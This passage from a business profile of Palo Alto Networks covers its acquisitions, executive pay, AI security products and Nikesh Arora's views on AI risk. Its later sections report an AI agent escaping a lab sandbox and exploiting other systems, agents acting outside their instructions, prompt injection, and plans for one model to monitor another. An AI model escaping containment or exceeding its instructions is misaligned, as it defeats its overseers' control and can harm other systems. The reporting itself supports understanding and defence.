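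This showed that the February 2024 forecast had not been the start of a collapse, but it is weaker evidence that platformization worked as Arora intended. Revenue growth did not return to its earlier rate, and the QRadar purchase added to the 2025 figures. Dipak Golechha, the finance chief, credited platformization for the growth in NGS ARR in early 2025, but nobody can know how much the company would have sold without the free periods.

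Arora set a goal of $15 billion in next-generation security annual recurring revenue (NGS ARR) by fiscal 2030, with 2,500 to 3,500 platformizations, according to Quartr's *Palo Alto Networks (PANW) Q4 2024 earnings summary*. Reaching $15 billion from the 2024 figure requires growth of about 24 per cent a year. That is slower than the company's growth so far, but the company would have to sustain it for six years.

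### The 2024 firewall flaw

On 12 April 2024, less than two months after asking customers to rely on it for more of their security, Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in some of its firewalls. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 because it let an attacker take control of a firewall over the internet without a password. Volexity, an American security firm, had discovered the attacks two days earlier and found signs that they had begun in late March. The American government gave its civilian agencies a week to protect their firewalls.

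Palo Alto Networks quickly released the first fixes, on 14 April, but had to withdraw its interim advice. It had told customers that they could protect themselves by switching off a particular feature, but the firewalls were still open to attack. Every large software company has serious flaws in its products, so this one does not show that Palo Alto Networks was unusually careless. The incident did expose a drawback of platformization, since a customer who buys everything from one vendor has fewer independent tools to catch an intruder when that vendor's product fails.

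### Reported pay and the shareholder votes

Arora's reported pay for fiscal 2018 was $125.1 million, although he worked only 39 business days of that year. As at Google, most of this was share awards, valued on the day they were granted. The company valued his options at about $65 million. They would be worth about $460 million if the share price tripled, but nothing if it fell below $198.50 and stayed there.

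American companies must let shareholders vote on executive pay, though the result does not bind the board. In 2017, before Arora joined, more than 94 per cent of the votes at Palo Alto Networks supported the company's executive pay. In 2018 shareholders rejected the pay plan that included his award, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Shareholders Oppose Executive Compensation For 2018*.

Shareholders rejected the company's executive pay again in December 2019, with holders of 67.3 per cent of the shares voting against and 14.6 per cent in favour. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Stockholders Again Oppose Executive Pay Packages* cites an analysis in which only 2.7 per cent of large and medium-sized American companies lost such a vote that year. The second defeat was more about nearly $105 million in options for Klarich, Zuk, Singh and the finance chief than about Arora, whose reported pay had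 fallen to $23.9 million. The board had given the four executives the type of award that shareholders had objected to a year earlier.

In June 2023 the board gave Arora a new award to persuade him to stay. His reported pay for that fiscal year was $151.4 million, 735 times that of the median employee and among the highest of any American chief executive. John Donovan, the lead independent director, defended the award by citing the rise in the company's market value from $19.1 billion just before Arora's appointment to $76.5 billion in July 2023. That rise is a stronger argument for having paid him well in 2018 than for the size of the new award, because his earlier shares and options had already rewarded him for it. His reported pay fell to $58 million in fiscal 2024, then rose to about $100 million in 2025, according to Webull.

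## AI security deals and public views on AI risk, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, many of Palo Alto Networks' customers were running AI models and agents alongside their ordinary software, and Arora began a second round of acquisitions. The four main deals totaled about $33 billion, more than ten times what the company spent on its eleven purchases between 2018 and 2021.

| Company | Agreed | Price | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
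|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | April 2025 | Not announced; press estimates up to $700m | Completed July 2025 | Tests and guards AI models |
| CyberArk | July 2025 | $25bn | Completed February 2026 | Controls who and what may log in |
| Chronosphere | November 2025 | $3.35bn | Completed January 2026 | Monitors running software |
| Applied Compute | November 2026 | $4.5bn | Awaiting regulatory clearance | Adapts and runs open-weight models |

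### Protecting models and agents

Protect AI's tools check AI models for malicious code and probe them with simulated attacks. Palo Alto Networks built them into Prisma AIRS, a product that finds the models and agents a customer is running, tests them and inspects the traffic to and from them. It looks for threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* that Prisma AIRS had more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) five quarters after its launch. It is the fastest-growing product in the company's history, but it accounts for less than 2 per cent of next-generation security (NGS) ARR.

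CyberArk, the largest purchase, sells identity security products. These control which people, programs and AI agents may log in and what they may do afterward. The company became known for protecting the accounts of administrators, who can change or delete almost anything. Arora argues that every AI agent now needs similar protection, because each has its own login details and can use them much faster than a person. For example, an agent that checks invoices should be able to read the invoices but not the payroll.

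On Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Arora cited an agent that had escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment) and exploited weaknesses in other systems. He blamed the failure to restrict its access properly. Tighter permissions would limit what such an agent could reach, but they are less useful against one that gets in through a software flaw or misuses access it needs.

Chronosphere's software collects measurements and error records from running programs so that engineers can find faults. Arora wants to use the same records to trace what AI agents do. Within two quarters of the purchase, Palo Alto Networks' recurring revenue from this kind of monitoring had more than doubled to over $500 million. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Arora said that a single frontier AI lab, which he did not name, accounted for more than $200 million of this revenue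 when the total had just passed $300 million.

The company also bought Koi and Portkey in smaller deals in 2026. Koi protects the AI tools on employees' own computers, and Portkey runs a gateway through which businesses can send, check and block requests to AI models.

### Applied Compute

On 18 November 2026 Arora announced a deal involving Applied Compute. He told The Wall Street Journal that it meant "venturing outside of cybersecurity". Applied Compute works with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. It specialises in post-training, which adapts a general model to particular tasks or data through further training. A bank could post-train an open-weight model on its past loan decisions and run it on its own computers, without sending those records to OpenAI or Anthropic.

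Three former OpenAI researchers founded Applied Compute in 2025. Dina (2026) noted in *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock* that investors had valued the start-up at $3.25 billion earlier in November. Within weeks, Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay almost 40 per cent more. The $4.5 billion price is 45 times Applied Compute's annualised revenue of $100 million, although about $500 million of the price covers cash and prepaid computing time that the start-up already owns.

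Palo Alto Networks will pay entirely in new shares, valued at $337.16 each. At that price, $4.5 billion comes to about 13.3 million shares, or 1.6 per cent of the 821 million that existed in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). Existing shareholders would therefore give up only a small part of the company. The company expects to complete the purchase between February and April 2027.

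Arora told analysts that, if the deal works, it could "dwarf" the security business. The company's own forecast is much more modest, with Applied Compute expected to add more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by fiscal 2029 (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). That would be ten times Applied Compute's present revenue but only about 5 per cent of the company's $20 billion target for NGS ARR in fiscal 2030. The company expects the purchase to lower its adjusted operating margin by up to two percentage points in fiscal 2028. It also plans to spend just under $3 billion on equipment and buildings by 2030, largely to run customers' models.

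Arora also gave a security reason for the purchase. Prisma AIRS relies partly on fixed rules, which cannot cover everything an agent might try. He wants one AI model to supervise another, and he argues that the same team should train both because the supervising model's makers must know how the other model is supposed to behave. He called it "insane" to think that a security company could stop a model whose workings it could not see.

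If he is right, Prisma AIRS can offer only limited protection to the many customers whose models come from other developers. However, a team that trains both the first model and its supervisor may overlook the same danger in both. Earlier on the call, Arora had said that trust in AI would require independent verification.

Fatima Boolani, an analyst at Citi, asked whether the company could stay neutral, like Switzerland, towards AI companies that might now become its competitors. Arora replied that the industry needed an end-to-end product before anyone built a "Switzerland product". He also said that Applied Compute's researchers would improve the company's own security tools, which would justify the purchase even if "we do nothing else". That claim is safer than the one about dwarfing the security business, but $4.5 billion is a high price for about 100 researchers.

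### The Mythos test

In April 2026 Arora's team gave an unreleased version of Anthropic's frontier model Mythos access to Palo Alto Networks' internal systems and told it to look for weaknesses. Garfinkle reports that the speed and scale at which it found them convinced Arora that cybersecurity had changed permanently. She does not report how many weaknesses the model found, how serious they were or whether an outside attacker could have reached them.

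In June Arora told analysts that, with early access to the leading labs' most advanced models, the company had completed a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in less than three weeks. He said that false alarms often reached 25 per cent, so people still had to check the results, and that the models did poorly at the final steps of fixing what they found.

Arora immediately saw the commercial value of Mythos and called it "the best marketing moment for the cybersecurity industry in history". Chief executives who had treated him like an insurance salesman now wanted to see him. By June, 1,200 customers had asked for meetings, and Palo Alto Networks was selling Frontier AI Defense, a service that uses frontier models to attack a customer's systems before criminals do.

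In November Arora said researchers were discovering severe flaws at nearly seven times the previous year's monthly average. Companies were struggling to install the fixes, and he believed hurried changes had contributed to several recent outages, which he did not name. Palo Alto Networks sells "virtual patching", which blocks attempts to exploit a flaw until the customer can install the real fix.

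He also claimed to have predicted that open-source models would match Mythos's hacking abilities within three to six months, and said this had now happened. In June he had said more vaguely that he expected more capable hacking systems around the world in that time. As an example of the new threat, he described a small group of hackers who had broken into 19 organisations at once. The case suggests that AI lets a few people attack many targets, but it does not show that open-source models are as capable as Mythos.

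### How much of the growth was bought

In the quarter to October 2026, Palo Alto Networks' revenue rose 39 per cent to $3.44 billion and NGS ARR rose 66 per cent to $9.73 billion. Both increases include contributions from CyberArk and Chronosphere, which the company did not own a year earlier. For the quarter to April, the company reported that NGS ARR grew 60 per cent, or 28 per cent without the two acquisitions.

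The November figures also imply like-for-like revenue growth of between 21 and 26 per cent. Network and AI security, which brought in about two-thirds of revenue, grew 20 per cent. The two other divisions grew 40 and 23 per cent pro forma, meaning as though the company had owned the same businesses in both years.

That is still faster than the 15 per cent revenue growth Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported for the quarter to January 2026, the last before CyberArk joined. Demand for protection against AI attacks is a likely reason for the faster growth. But Arora said some customers were also buying hardware early because component prices were rising, and those sales may not be repeated.

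The company expects NGS ARR to grow 26 to 27 per cent in the year to July 2027, excluding Applied Compute. This forecast gives a cleaner comparison because both years' figures will include CyberArk and Chronosphere. The company's NGS ARR target for fiscal 2030 was $15 billion in 2024 and is now $20 billion. Reaching it from $9.1 billion in July 2026 would require growth of about 22 per cent a year.

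Profits are much lower under standard accounting. Operating profit for the October quarter fell to $96 million, less than 3 per cent of revenue, from $309 million a year earlier, according to AktienCheck's *Palo-Alto-Networks-Aktie* (2026). Net profit rose to $482 million only because of a $457 million tax benefit. The company prefers an adjusted operating profit of $1.06 billion, or 31 per cent of revenue, which leaves out share awards to employees and most acquisition costs.

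The full-year results explain much of the gap. In fiscal 2026, Palo Alto Networks' revenue rose 24 per cent to $11.48 billion, while its operating profit under standard accounting fell from $1.24 billion to $695 million (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). Amortization of acquired technology and similar assets almost quadrupled to $638 million. These charges use no cash, so there is a case for excluding them. The case is weaker for share awards, which cost $1.7 billion, because they are a regular part of employees' pay.

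### AI labs as competitors

AI labs have begun to offer their models directly to companies as security tools. Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' product chief, told Garfinkle that he did not believe companies would "trust the big AI labs to provide their cybersecurity". This is a prediction, and he stands to benefit if it proves correct.

Arora argues that if everyone can use the same frontier models, the advantage goes to whoever has the best data and can act on it. Palo Alto Networks has more than 125 million sensors on customers' networks, devices and cloud systems, and many of them can block an attack. A lab selling only a model would have to persuade customers to give it similar access. This access protects the company's core business better than it protects newer services such as Frontier AI Defense, which depend heavily on the labs' models. Arora expects such testing to become a standard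 part of security platforms in about two years.

The labs are also suppliers and customers of Palo Alto Networks. The company says it was the first certified commercial partner for Mythos 5, and a frontier lab is Chronosphere's largest known customer. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who often asks Arora for advice, told Garfinkle that it would be hard to patch every bug on the internet and that "we need a new model of cybersecurity". Arora makes much the same argument when he sells virtual patching.

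### Slowing down AI

Altman and Arora disagree about the pace of AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Arora called the proposal a "NINJA MOVE" on X, and later told CNBC that the AI companies wanted sympathy from regulators and a free pass on liability. *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’* (Constantin, 2026) reports no evidence for this accusation, which, even if true, would not show that a slowdown was a bad idea.

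Those who want a slowdown argue that safety measures need time to catch up, particularly after the year's incidents of agents acting outside their instructions. They want the labs to slow down together because a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. Some of Arora's statements support their case. He has told investors that companies cannot install fixes fast enough, that the flood of fixes will last at least another 18 months and that smarter models will make static human controls obsolete.

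In the CNBC interview, Arora called a slowdown "unrealistic". He argued that some developers would break ranks, so holding back the frontier labs, which he considers the most responsible, made no sense. This is a serious objection to a voluntary agreement, but a weaker one to rules that governments enforce. If open models catch up within six months, as Arora believes, the leading labs could not pause for long without losing their lead. But if the developers catching up are partly copying the leaders, slowing the leaders would also give defenders more time before each new ability reached criminals.

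Arora doubted that the United States and China would agree on AI safety soon because, he said, American politicians and executives have not agreed among themselves on what they want. That disagreement makes a broad treaty unlikely in the near future, but it is a weaker objection to narrower steps, such as the American proposal that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents.

He also said that companies should hold back any product they do not trust to be safe. He did not explain why the competition that would defeat a slowdown would not also push companies to release products too early. Holding back a product would also not prevent accidents during development, such as Arora's example of the agent that escaped its sandbox inside a frontier lab.

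In September, an Anthropic researcher put forward a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Later that month, Arora told CNBC that this was "highly unlikely" and that the real probability was "extremely small", but he gave little argument for his view. He added that it was "our job" to build the necessary guardrails, so his low estimate seems to depend partly on safety work that the industry has not finished.

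Both sides have money at stake. Palo Alto Networks' shares nearly doubled in 2026 because investors expected it to benefit from AI, according to MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026). The company gains when models get better at hacking and when customers deploy more agents, and a slowdown could delay both. The leading labs could gain from rules that protected their position or limited their liability, but they would also have to wait longer to sell more capable models.
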